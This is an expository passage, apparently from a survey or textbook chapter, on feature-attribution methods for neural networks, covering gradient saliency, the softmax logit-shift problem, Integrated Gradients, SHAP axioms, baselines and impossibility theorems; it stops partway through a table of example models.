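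The other difficulty is that tiny effects add up. Suppose every derivative in that photograph has a size of 0.001. Changing any one number by 0.01 moves the output by 0.00001, but changing all of them by 0.01, each in the direction that raises the output, raises it by about 1.5. The gradient contains this information, but it is hard to see in a heat map of separate pixels. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) therefore replaces the pixel map with directions in image space along which the predicted probabilities change quickly or slowly.

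### Adding the same function to every logit

As described so far, the gradient accurately measures only how a network's output responds to very small changes in its input. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) found a problem with the gradients of logits, which many saliency methods use, that remains even for changes this small.

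Take any classifier that ends in softmax, and any function g(x) of the input. Build a second classifier that computes g(x) and adds it to every logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and those have not changed, so the probability of class k stays the same:

exp(zₖ + g) / Σ exp(zⱼ + g) = eᵍ exp(zₖ) / (eᵍ Σ exp(zⱼ)) = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

This holds for every input, but the gradient of each logit has changed from ∇zₖ to ∇zₖ + ∇g, where g can be any differentiable function.

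For example, let g be 100 times the brightness of the pixel in the top left corner. Its derivative is 100 for that pixel and 0 for all the others. Suppose that the corner has a brightness of 0.5 in a photograph of a dog:

| | Original network | Altered network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logits for dog, cat and boat | 2, 1, 0 | 52, 51, 50 |
| Probabilities | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Derivative of the dog logit for a pixel on the nose | 3 | 3 |
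| Derivative of the dog logit for the corner pixel | 0.02 | 100.02 |

A saliency map of the altered network would show one bright dot in the corner and almost nothing on the dog. The map would be correct about the dog logit, since raising the corner pixel by 0.01 raises that logit by 1, but it also raises the cat and boat logits by 1. Someone who concludes from the map that the network chose "dog" because of the corner is wrong, because the added term has no effect on the choice.

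In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) modified VGG19, an image network, by adding to every logit ten times the total activity at the top left position of the last pooling layer, a late stage where each position covers a large part of the image. They then drew heat maps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer instead of at the pixels. In the maps computed from logits, the highlighted area moved to the upper left corner whether the picture showed a football, a maze or a dog, while the maps computed from probabilities did not change.

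Lerma and Lucas argue that training has no means of correcting such a network. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so its derivative with respect to the added term g is zero, and the same data would train both networks in the same way. Ordinary training could therefore settle on almost any g, even if nobody intends it. This shows that logit gradients can mislead, but not that they often do. In fact, the gradient maps of ordinary networks usually somewhat resemble the object in the picture, and Srinivas and Fleuret wanted to know why.

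### The implicit density model

Their hypothesis starts from a second way to read the logits. A classifier's logits can define a probability density over images and labels together:

p(x, k) = exp(zₖ(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total equal 1. Dividing p(x, k) by its sum over all classes gives the softmax formula again, so this reading fits the classifier's outputs perfectly. Nobody trained the network to model images, which is why Srinivas and Fleuret call the density implicit. Adding g to every logit multiplies the density of image x by the same factor for every class. In other words, g changes how common the image is supposed to be, without changing which label suits it.

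If all classes are equally common, the gradient of the dog logit is also the gradient of log p(x | dog). It shows which small changes would make the image more typical of dog pictures. These may differ from the changes that would make the network more confident that the picture shows a dog and not a cat. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that gradient maps look sensible because the network's implicit density happens to resemble the real distribution of images in each class.

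To test it, they strengthened or weakened the resemblance and looked at how the gradients changed. They used score matching, a technique that fits the gradient of a log density to data without requiring Z. They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One network's training loss included a score-matching term, another's included a term that pushed the density away from the data, and another's included a penalty on large gradients. To check the densities, they started from random inputs, adjusted them step by step to raise the logit of a chosen class, and had a separately trained classifier label the results.

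| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Generated images recognised as the intended class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| With score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| With reversed score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| With a penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

Srinivas and Fleuret next replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's average colour and measured how well each network still classified the images. If the gradients are informative, those pixels should matter least. The networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty did best, and the network with reversed score matching did worst. Since replacing pixels may affect some networks less than others, they also used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to replace for the ordinary network. Gradients from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks identified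 its unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did.

That last result counts against reading a gradient map as a record of one network's reasoning, because the better map came from a different network. It fits the idea that the maps partly reflect what the images are like. The evidence for the density hypothesis itself is more mixed. The gradient penalty isn't defined in terms of a density, yet it beat score matching in the main comparison. Both methods also make a network smoother, which might improve its gradient maps even if its density is no better. The recognition figures were also erratic. Changing one setting of score matching by a factor of ten moved the figure from 40.72% to 73.39%, and the best setting reached 85.64%. Srinivas and Fleuret don't claim to know why ordinary training would produce a good density. They advise practitioners to avoid using logit gradients as explanations.

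A more direct test uses images in which the researcher has planted the informative part, as *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) does with the BlockMNIST dataset.

### Gradients of probabilities, logit differences and the loss

There is a simple reply to the softmax problem, which is to differentiate something that g cannot affect. In the difference between the dog logit and the cat logit, g cancels. It also cancels in the gradient of a probability, which Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out as

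∇pₖ = pₖ · (∇zₖ − Σ pⱼ∇zⱼ)

The sum is the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. If every logit gradient grows by ∇g, so does the average, and the subtraction removes ∇g. In the altered dog classifier, the corner pixel's extra 100 disappears. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, apply the same idea to heat maps from a late layer. They prove that adding the same arbitrary map to every class's map leaves the prediction unchanged, and that subtracting one class's map from another's removes the added map.

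The choice of which quantity to differentiate matters in ordinary networks as well. In *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), Wang and Wang argued that an explanation for a single class misses what separates that class from the others, because features that support one class may also support its rivals. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge repeated the experiments on nine networks in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025), changing each pixel of ImageNet photographs by at most 0.003 in the direction given by a gradient. Following the logit gradient raised the logit, while following the contrastive gradient, which is proportional to the gradient of the probability, raised the probability and the accuracy.

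They also tested a network that identifies bird species, using photographs where the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They kept the regions that a Grad-CAM map marked as favouring this runner-up and blurred the rest. The runner-up's average share of the top two species' combined probability rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with maps based on logits, and to 0.759 with maps based on probabilities.

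Some evidence favours logits over probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient methods gave markedly different results for the two, and that explaining logits located the relevant features better. Probabilities also reintroduce saturation. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so a network's most confident predictions have the smallest gradients. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, but suggest logits for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. A logit difference avoids both problems, but the user has to choose which class to compare "dog" with.

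Srinivas and Fleuret also warn against relying on the gradient of the loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so g cannot affect it, but a small, rapid ripple in the loss can greatly change its gradient. For example, adding 0.001 · sin(100,000 · x₁) to the loss, where x₁ is the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its derivative with respect to x₁ by as much as 100. They add that the loss and its gradient are close to zero for confident predictions, so even slight noise from training could outweigh the gradient.

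With the ripple, unlike the softmax problem, the two networks' outputs do differ, and the derivative correctly measures a real sensitivity. But the ripple repeats every 0.00006, whereas brightness in an ordinary digital photograph changes in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. Even the smallest change to the pixel would skip over more than 60 ripples, so the derivative would be accurate only for changes too small to occur in such a photograph.

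### Whether sensitivity is importance

Potyka and colleagues think gradients have been criticized unfairly. They attribute many of the reported failures to discrete data, which for them includes words and whole-number pixel values, and they defend the gradient for differentiable classifiers on continuous features such as blood sugar or body mass. They define faithfulness more narrowly than Jacovi and Goldberg do, using two conditions. First, the sign of a feature's score must match the direction in which the output moves when that feature rises slightly. Second, the scores must predict how much the output moves when the features change slightly, with an error that shrinks faster than the change in the features.

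They prove that the gradient meets both conditions and is the only attribution that meets the second. The sign condition is weak, since a method that gave every feature a score of zero would pass it. The size condition is what singles out the gradient, and it is almost the definition of a derivative. The theorem is therefore correct but persuasive only to those who already want scores that predict small changes. It is useful to them because it rules out a better method. Other theorists have proved a similar result, that gradients succeed at a certain local task where SHAP can do no better than guessing.

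*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* compares attributions with the weights of logistic regression models, whose workings are fully known. The models classified banknotes, breast tumours and diabetes risk. A rank correlation of 1 means that a method ranked the features in the same order as their weights.

| Method | Diabetes | Banknotes | Breast tumours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
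| LIME | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| SHAP | 0.166 | −0.073 | 0.272 |

In a linear model, a SHAP value depends on both the feature's weight and how far the feature is from its average. A feature with a large positive weight should therefore get a negative score in a patient whose value is below average, and a score near zero in a patient whose value is close to average. For the first patient in the diabetes test data, body mass index has a weight of 2.855, a gradient of 0.542 and a SHAP value of −0.006. Those numbers could all be right if the patient's body mass index was just below average. The low correlations show that SHAP values are not weights, as expected, so Potyka and colleagues go too far in concluding that SHAP does not capture the true behaviour of these classifiers at all.

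Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024), in *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?*, accept that gradients measure sensitivity by definition but deny that sensitivity is the same as importance. In their experiments, gradients did not necessarily find the important features. The Alan Turing Institute's *Gradient Saliency*, a guide for practitioners, also warns that the method indicates only local gradient information and not causal importance. The warning is sensible, but the contrast between "local" and "causal" is misleading, because a gradient does give causal information about the network, though only about the effects of very small changes to the input.

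*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for geoscience, gives an example in which sensitivity and contribution differ. The output is sin(x₁) + cos(x₂), and both inputs are 0, so the output is 1. Its derivative is 1 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂, so it is sensitive only to x₁. But sin(0) is 0 and cos(0) is 1, so the whole output comes from the term that contains x₂. Comparing the input with a baseline of zero would give both features a score of 0, because both are already at the baseline. Sensitivity and contribution also have different units, since a sensitivity is an amount of output per unit of input, such as degrees of warming per metre of altitude, while a contribution is an amount of output.

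*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) shows the same split in the Lorenz-63 system, a set of equations for chaotic motion in three variables, x, y and z. Gradient times input gives x and y little credit near the centre of the system's path, because their values there are close to zero. It gives z the most credit near the top, where z is furthest from zero, so the scores partly reflect the choice of zero point.

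*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no saliency method can satisfy both a local notion of importance and a global one that requires the scores to account for the whole output. In the simplest case, a single linear region of a ReLU network, the slopes are constant but the output varies from point to point, so scores that add up to the output must vary too.

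Most of the dispute is therefore about what "importance" means. Both sides would agree on the output of the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) for every value of x. At x = 2, Potyka and colleagues would still score x at 0 while their critics would call x important, and no experiment on the network could change either answer. Potyka and colleagues partly concede this when they call it a philosophical question whether scores should represent the gradient.

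But part of the dispute is about whether features with large gradients also tend to be the ones whose removal changes a prediction. This is an empirical question, and the answer can vary from one network to another. The theorems about vanishingly small changes cannot settle it, and Yasin and colleagues' experiments suggest that the answer is sometimes no. A doctor can use the gradient to estimate how a slightly lower glucose reading would affect a diabetes model's output, but a patient who asks whether high glucose is the reason for a warning needs to know what the model would have predicted at a specified different glucose level.

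## What Integrated Gradients and SHAP guarantee

Integrated Gradients and SHAP are meant to account for the effects of large changes to the input, which a gradient can miss. Both compare the network's output on the actual input with its output on a baseline, then divide the whole difference among the features. They divide it differently, and their creators defended each method with a theorem showing that it is the only one with certain desirable properties.

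### Adding up slopes along a path

For a function of one feature, the fundamental theorem of calculus connects slopes to large changes:

f(x) − f(x′) = ∫ f′(t) dt, from x′ to x

The gradient at x is only the last of these slopes. Integrated Gradients extends the formula to many features by moving them all at once, in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. After a fraction α of the journey, the input is at x′ + α(x − x′). Feature i moves at a constant speed of xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so by the chain rule the output changes at the rate

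df/dα = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 gives

f(x) − f(x′) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα

Each term of the sum on the right is one feature's Integrated Gradients score, so the scores add up to the change in output (the summation property).

The saturating function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose gradient is 0 at x = 2, now gets a sensible score. With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half:

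average slope = ½

score = (2 − 0) · ½ = 1

The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog describes the same repair in an image network that gave a photograph of a fireboat a probability of 0.999961 for the right label. The scores from gradient times input summed to only 0.000046. The output had levelled off once the photograph reached about a fifth of its full brightness, so the gradient at full brightness was tiny. The gradients were much larger in the darker copies, and strongest on the boat and its spout of water. The theorem guarantees the better total, but the better-looking map is only evidence of plausibility.

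The straight line is one of many paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1). For the product x₁ · x₂, it gives each input a score of ½. If x₁ rises first and then x₂, the output stays at 0 during the first stage and rises to 1 during the second, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1. Both pairs of scores add up to 1, so the summation property does not determine which pair is right.

### Averaging over orders

SHAP adds features one at a time, each in a single step from absent to present, and averages the resulting change in the model's output over all possible orders. It uses no derivatives, so it can measure a feature's effect even if the output is flat near the input.

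Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, discuss a species of beetle whose wings grow unusually long at certain temperatures if the beetle has either of two mutations. Suppose a model outputs 1 for long wings and 0 otherwise, and one beetle has the right temperature T and both mutations, M₁ and M₂. The output jumps to 1 when the temperature and at least one mutation are in place:

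| Order of adding features | Feature that raises the output to 1 |
| --- | --- |
| T, M₁, M₂ | M₁ |
| T, M₂, M₁ | M₂ |
| M₁, T, M₂ | T |
| M₂, T, M₁ | T |
| M₁, M₂, T | T |
| M₂, M₁, T | T |

The temperature changes the output in four of the six orders and each mutation changes it in one, so the scores are ⅔, ⅙ and ⅙. Within any order, each jump starts at the output where the previous one ended, so the credits add up to the total change, and so do their averages across the orders.

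The factorials in the general formula count these orders. The features in a set S can be arranged in |S|! ways before feature i, and the remaining features can be arranged in (d − |S| − 1)! ways after it. There are d! orders in total.

Lundberg and Lee proved that a linear fit to masked copies of an input, as in LIME, returns the exact Shapley values if the copies are weighted correctly. The largest weights go to copies with almost all features present or almost all missing. Their software estimates the values by fitting to a sample of the copies.

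Integrated Gradients and SHAP are more closely related than their formulas suggest. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) divide each feature's change from baseline to input into many small steps, then shuffle the steps of all the features together. As the steps shrink, nearly every shuffled path stays close to the straight line from baseline to input, and for a smooth function the Shapley scores approach those of Integrated Gradients.

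### Truth or fair division

With a fixed baseline, both methods have the following properties, although Integrated Gradients needs the gradient to exist along its path:

| Property | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Summation | The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output scores 0 |
| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature's score is not 0 |
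| Implementation invariance | Networks with the same output for every input get the same scores |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sums of their scores |
| Symmetry | Two features that play interchangeable roles and have equal values get equal scores |

The dummy property requires a score of 0 for any feature the network ignores. No intervention on such a feature can change the output, so a nonzero score would suggest an effect that does not exist. But a feature with a score of 0 can still affect the output. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) outputs the smaller of its inputs. At (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline. Yet setting x₂ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. SHAP gives ½ to each input, and Sundararajan and colleagues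 concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

Sensitivity also concerns whether an attribution is true, but it rarely applies because it covers only pairs of inputs that differ in one feature. A photograph and a black image, for example, differ in nearly every pixel.

Implementation invariance means that the scores depend on the function a network computes, not on its wiring. If two differently wired networks compute the same function, a method with this property therefore cannot show which input each computation ran through. Some practical versions of Integrated Gradients and SHAP violate implementation invariance. Deep SHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks, applies Shapley's formula layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi show that for the product of three features, all equal to 1, it gives scores of ¼, ¼ and ½ if the network multiplies the first two features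 first, but ½, ¼ and ¼ if it multiplies the last two first.

Integrated Gradients can also give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, if the gradient does not exist along the path. The networks ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) both compute max(x₁, x₂) for inputs of zero or more. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two inputs are always equal, and max has no derivative there. Software usually treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as 0, which produces scores of 1 and 0 for the first network and 0 and 1 for the second. These scores match the structure of the networks, since the first passes x₁ directly through a ReLU and the second does the same with x₂, but setting the slope to 1 would swap the scores.

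The summation property is a rule of fair division, like the requirement that people's payments for a shared project add up to the bill. The effects of removing features need not add up to any particular total. In AND, removing either input lowers the output by 1, so the two effects add up to 2, although the output was only 1. In OR, they add up to 0. Scores equal to these effects would therefore violate the property. Summation and linearity are also the main assumptions behind a proof that scores satisfying both can be no better than guessing for predicting the effects of some changes to a feature.

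Linearity is consistent with claims about removal, since the effect of removing a feature from a sum of two models is the sum of its effects on each. Kumar and colleagues nevertheless cite a game theory textbook that calls this condition "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. Without linearity, a method could divide the total equally among all features that have any effect and still satisfy summation, dummy and symmetry. For 3x₁ − 2x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, that method gives ½ to each feature, even though increasing x₂ always lowers the output.

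The blog defends symmetry on the grounds that there is no reason to blame two symmetric variables differently. This argument is about fairness, but equal scores are also correct for any causal claim that depends only on the function.

### What the uniqueness theorems leave open

Four of these properties together uniquely determine the Shapley value. The proof in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) uses unanimity games, whose value is 1 if every member of some team is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside the team are dummies and score 0. Each of the team's n members scores 1/n, by symmetry and summation. Every other game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so linearity determines the remaining scores.

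Lundberg and Lee used a different set of conditions: summation, a rule that missing features score 0, and consistency. Consistency means that if a feature adds at least as much to one model's output as to another's, whichever other features are present, its score must be at least as high for the first model. They claimed that these conditions make symmetry unnecessary. Sundararajan and Najmi refuted this with a method that always adds the features in the same order. It meets all three conditions, yet for a product of three features it gives the whole score to the last one. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a similar counterexample and proves a corrected theorem that includes symmetry. The correction doesn't change SHAP scores, but it shows that equal treatment has to be required as a separate condition.

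Integrated Gradients has a weaker claim to uniqueness than its creators' theorem may suggest, because the theorem covers only methods that use a single path. Among those, it is the only symmetric one. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that a method can also average over several paths, as the Shapley value does. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that with continuous features, infinitely many methods satisfy summation, dummy, linearity and symmetry, so singling out one method takes further conditions. One condition, used for both Integrated Gradients and SHAP, is that scores don't depend on units, so that a temperature gets the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Integrated Gradients is then the only method that also satisfies proportionality, which requires scores to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. SHAP with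 a fixed baseline is the only one that instead satisfies demand monotonicity, which requires that raising a feature never lowers its score if the output never falls as that feature rises.

For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients attributes 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, while SHAP attributes 170 and 46. Setting x₁ to zero would lower the output by 215, and setting x₂ to zero would lower it by 91. Neither method's attributions equal these effects, and no experiment on the function could show which method divides the output correctly.

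### Why OR and AND get the same scores

OR and AND both output 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at the input (1, 1). SHAP divides the increase as follows:

| Order | Credit to x₁ and x₂ in OR | Credit to x₁ and x₂ in AND |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁, then x₂ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

In OR the first input to arrive gets all the credit, and in AND the last one does. Averaging over both orders erases the difference. With two features, the SHAP score of x₁ is

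φ₁ = ½ · [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ · [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

The first bracket is what x₁ adds on its own. The second is what x₁ adds when x₂ is already there, which is also how much the output would fall without x₁:

| Function | What x₁ adds on its own | Fall in output without x₁ | SHAP score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OR | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| AND | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | ½ | ½ | ½ |

An input that scores ½ may therefore be necessary for the output, unnecessary for it, or responsible for exactly half of it. Any method with the summation and symmetry properties must divide a total of 1 equally between two interchangeable inputs, so it gives each input ½ in all three functions. Reporting the two numbers separately instead of averaging them can distinguish the functions.

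The beetle's scores mix the two in the same way. The wings would be normal without the right temperature, but losing either mutation alone would change nothing. Kumar and colleagues note that people explaining such a case tend to prefer the necessary cause, and they object to splitting the "yes" among all three. The temperature gets the highest score, but a reader who sees ⅙ for a mutation cannot tell that the mutation was unnecessary.

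A positive SHAP score also doesn't mean that increasing the feature would increase the output. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the population. The average output is 0, and a person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so x gets a SHAP score of 2. But increasing x from 1 would lower that person's output.

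### Choosing a baseline

All these scores explain why the network's output differs from its output for a baseline, so changing the baseline changes what they explain. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that users can read the scores as dividing up the output itself. They also want the baseline to contain no signal, because an attacker can alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero, and attributions that used this photograph as a baseline could pick up traces of the alteration. Both a black image and random noise would meet this requirement, but they find that black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

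With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of 0, however the network uses it, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0. If a network recognised pandas by their black patches, the map would leave the patches blank. SHAP with a black baseline also scores these pixels 0, because replacing a black pixel with a black pixel changes nothing.

A baseline can also be chosen to exclude certain features from the explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that for a rejected loan applicant, the baseline should match the applicant on every feature the applicant cannot change, such as age. Those features then score 0, and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change. This is useful to the applicant, but age can score 0 even if the model used it.

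If the baseline is an average over many inputs, the prediction is compared with an average output, which the network might not produce for any possible input. The two methods also test the network on different inputs. Integrated Gradients dims the whole photograph evenly, while SHAP turns some pixels black and leaves the rest unchanged. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that these combinations could distort SHAP's scores because they are unlike anything in the training data.

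### Filling in the missing features

When SHAP uses a distribution as its baseline, someone has to choose between the conditional and interventional versions. The conditional version fills in missing features with values that fit the known ones, while the interventional version fills them in without regard to the known ones. The two agree if the features are independent but can differ sharply otherwise.

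Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through the case of a model f = x₁ whose unread second feature always equals the first. Each feature is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. At the input (1, 1), the expected output depends on what is known:

| Known features | Conditional | Interventional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
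| x₂ only | 1 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, learning x₂ first raises the expected output by ½, and learning it second adds nothing. The average of the two is ¼, so x₂ scores as much as x₁ even though the model doesn't use it. In the interventional version, x₂ scores 0 and x₁ scores ½.

The conditional scores seem to break the dummy property, which the Shapley value is supposed to guarantee. Janzing and colleagues explain that the guarantee applies to the set function v, which depends on x₂ even though the model f does not. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model they trained on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of ten features, but the conditional method gave nonzero scores to the other seven. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical, because no two patients then had the same value for any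 feature, so any one feature was enough to identify the patient.

Janzing and colleagues' case for the interventional version rests on separating the features of a real object from the numbers that someone feeds into the program. In the world, two features may be linked by a common cause. But whoever sets the program's first input to a new value leaves its second input alone. In Pearl's notation, for a set T of features that we choose to fix,

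E[f | do(x_T)] = the average of f with x_T fixed and the other inputs drawn from their usual joint distribution

Fixing some inputs breaks their links to the other inputs but leaves the links among those other inputs intact. This argument doesn't require knowing how the features influence each other in the world, because the inputs cause the output by construction. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, which are hard to compute, and approximated them by assuming that the features were independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that this approximation was the right quantity to compute, and that later researchers who tried to improve it made it worse.

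Janzing and colleagues also tested the two versions of SHAP on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone movement data, and the interventional scores came closer to the true contributions. The experiments add little to the argument because the researchers defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which is exactly the interventional SHAP score of a linear model.

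The main objection is that interventional SHAP runs the model on inputs that could never occur. Kumar and colleagues imagine a dataset whose third column is always the product of the first two. Changing the third column alone creates a row that breaks this rule, and because the model was not trained on such rows, its output may not be sensible. Kumar and colleagues also cite a practical danger. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated illegally on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones that SHAP's software generates, which made the explanations look fair.

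Conditional SHAP could also help an auditor find out whether a lender's model tracks ethnicity through postcodes, even if ethnicity is not among its inputs. But the scores depend on which columns the auditor lists. For example, if a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, A's conditional score at the input (1, 1) is 0.375. Adding a third column that duplicates B raises A's score to 0.417, although the model and its predictions are the same. For cases where it is known which feature causes the other, *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. This gives a redundant effect no credit, but the scores no longer satisfy symmetry.

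*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends ignoring the known features when the aim is to explain the model, and conditioning on them when the aim is to explain the wider system around it. That seems right. If two features are always equal in the data, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ give the same output on every realistic input, and conditional SHAP gives them the same scores. Only interventional SHAP gives them different scores, because it also uses inputs on which their outputs differ. Janzing and colleagues therefore have the better argument about the causes of a network's prediction. The objection about unrealistic inputs still matters, because a correct average over impossible cases may reveal little about how the network behaves on possible ones.

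### Starting from boxes instead of axioms

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, think the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that when a model is nearly linear, any method with the summation, dummy and linearity properties, plus a continuity condition, gives roughly the same scores as gradient times input. The allowed difference grows with the number of features and the curvature of the model. They hope to extend the result to ReLU networks by smoothing out the kinks, but the curvature at a kink grows without limit as the smoothing shrinks, so the bound no longer limits the difference. For example, for the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, gradient times input gives a score of 0, while the summation property requires 1.

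Their replacement keeps only linearity and continuity. Continuity means that if a series of models approaches f, with the largest error over all inputs shrinking to zero, their scores must approach the scores for f. They start with the simplest models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and choose scores for those. Any continuous model is the limit of weighted sums of boxes, so the choice for boxes determines the scores for every model. With two features between 0 and 1, one natural choice leads to

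score of x₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy

This is the average output when x₁ keeps its value and the other feature takes each of its values equally often. Other choices for the boxes give other averages, some of which follow the data distribution. For a ReLU network, the integral becomes a weighted sum over the network's linear regions.

The continuity condition is an improvement because it rules out methods, including Integrated Gradients, whose scores can change greatly when the model's outputs barely change. For example, adding 0.001 · sin(100,000 · (x₁ − x₂)) to a model changes its output by at most 0.001. The added term is 0 along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but its derivatives there with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 100 and −100. Integrated Gradients therefore adds 100 to the score of x₁ and subtracts 100 from the score of x₂. These changes cancel, so the summation property still holds.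 SHAP with a fixed baseline depends only on the model's outputs at a finite number of inputs, so such a small change in output can change its scores only slightly.

Dropping the summation property also lets the formula distinguish OR from AND. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), which computes OR, it gives each input a score of 1 at (1, 1), because holding either input at 1 keeps the output at 1 whatever the other does. For the product x₁ · x₂, which computes AND, it gives each input ½ at the same point. The score thus measures how close a feature is to being sufficient for the output.

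But Taimeskhanov and Garreau also drop the dummy property. For f = x₁, the formula gives x₂, which the model ignores, a score of ½ at every input. If x₁ is 0.2, it scores only 0.2, so the ignored feature appears more important than the one the model uses. The ½ correctly describes the average output with x₂ held fixed, but not what x₂ contributed. Subtracting the model's overall average output, which the framework allows, would reduce x₂'s score to 0. But for the two formulas above, the same subtraction would leave OR's inputs with ⅙ each and AND's with ¼ each, so the inputs that are sufficient on their own would no longer score higher.

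## The proof that common methods can do no better than guessing

A loan applicant who receives a SHAP score for income usually wants to know whether earning more would help, and an engineer who receives a score for a watermark wants to know whether the network relies on it. Both are asking what the network would do if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that scores from Integrated Gradients and SHAP can be no better than random guessing at answering such questions. The proof also covers any other method that has both the summation property and linearity.

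### Turning the user's question into a test

In the proof, the user picks one feature and a neighbourhood, meaning all values of that feature within some distance δ of its current value. The user then compares two hypotheses about how the network behaves in that neighbourhood. In the watermark example, the null hypothesis is that the output stays constant, and the alternative is that it varies significantly. In the loan example, one hypothesis is that the output rises with income, and the other is that it falls.

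The user sees the attribution but doesn't run the network. A test is any rule that turns the scores into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. It could be as simple as "reject if the watermark's score is above 0.1", or it could combine the scores of all the features in some way that nobody has thought of yet. Two numbers measure how good a test is:

- Specificity is the probability that the test keeps the null hypothesis when it is true.
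- Sensitivity is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false.

Both numbers describe the model on which the test does worst. A perfect test has a specificity and a sensitivity of 1. Someone who ignores the attribution, rolls a die and rejects the null hypothesis on a six has a sensitivity of 1/6 and a specificity of 5/6. Any other way of guessing at random also gives two numbers that add up to 1. According to the theorem, no test that uses only these attributions can do better:

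sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The theorem assumes that the models considered include piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent, and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood. The second assumption holds, for example, when a bright pixel has a black baseline and the question is about slightly brighter or darker pixels.

### Three models with the same score

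One feature is enough to show why the theorem is true. Suppose that the feature's value is 0 and the baseline is 2. The summation property then leaves no choice about the score, which has to be f(0) − f(2). Here are three small models, where t is the value of the feature:

| Model | Formula | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rising | t − 3 · ReLU(t − 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
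| Falling | −t + ReLU(t − 1) | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
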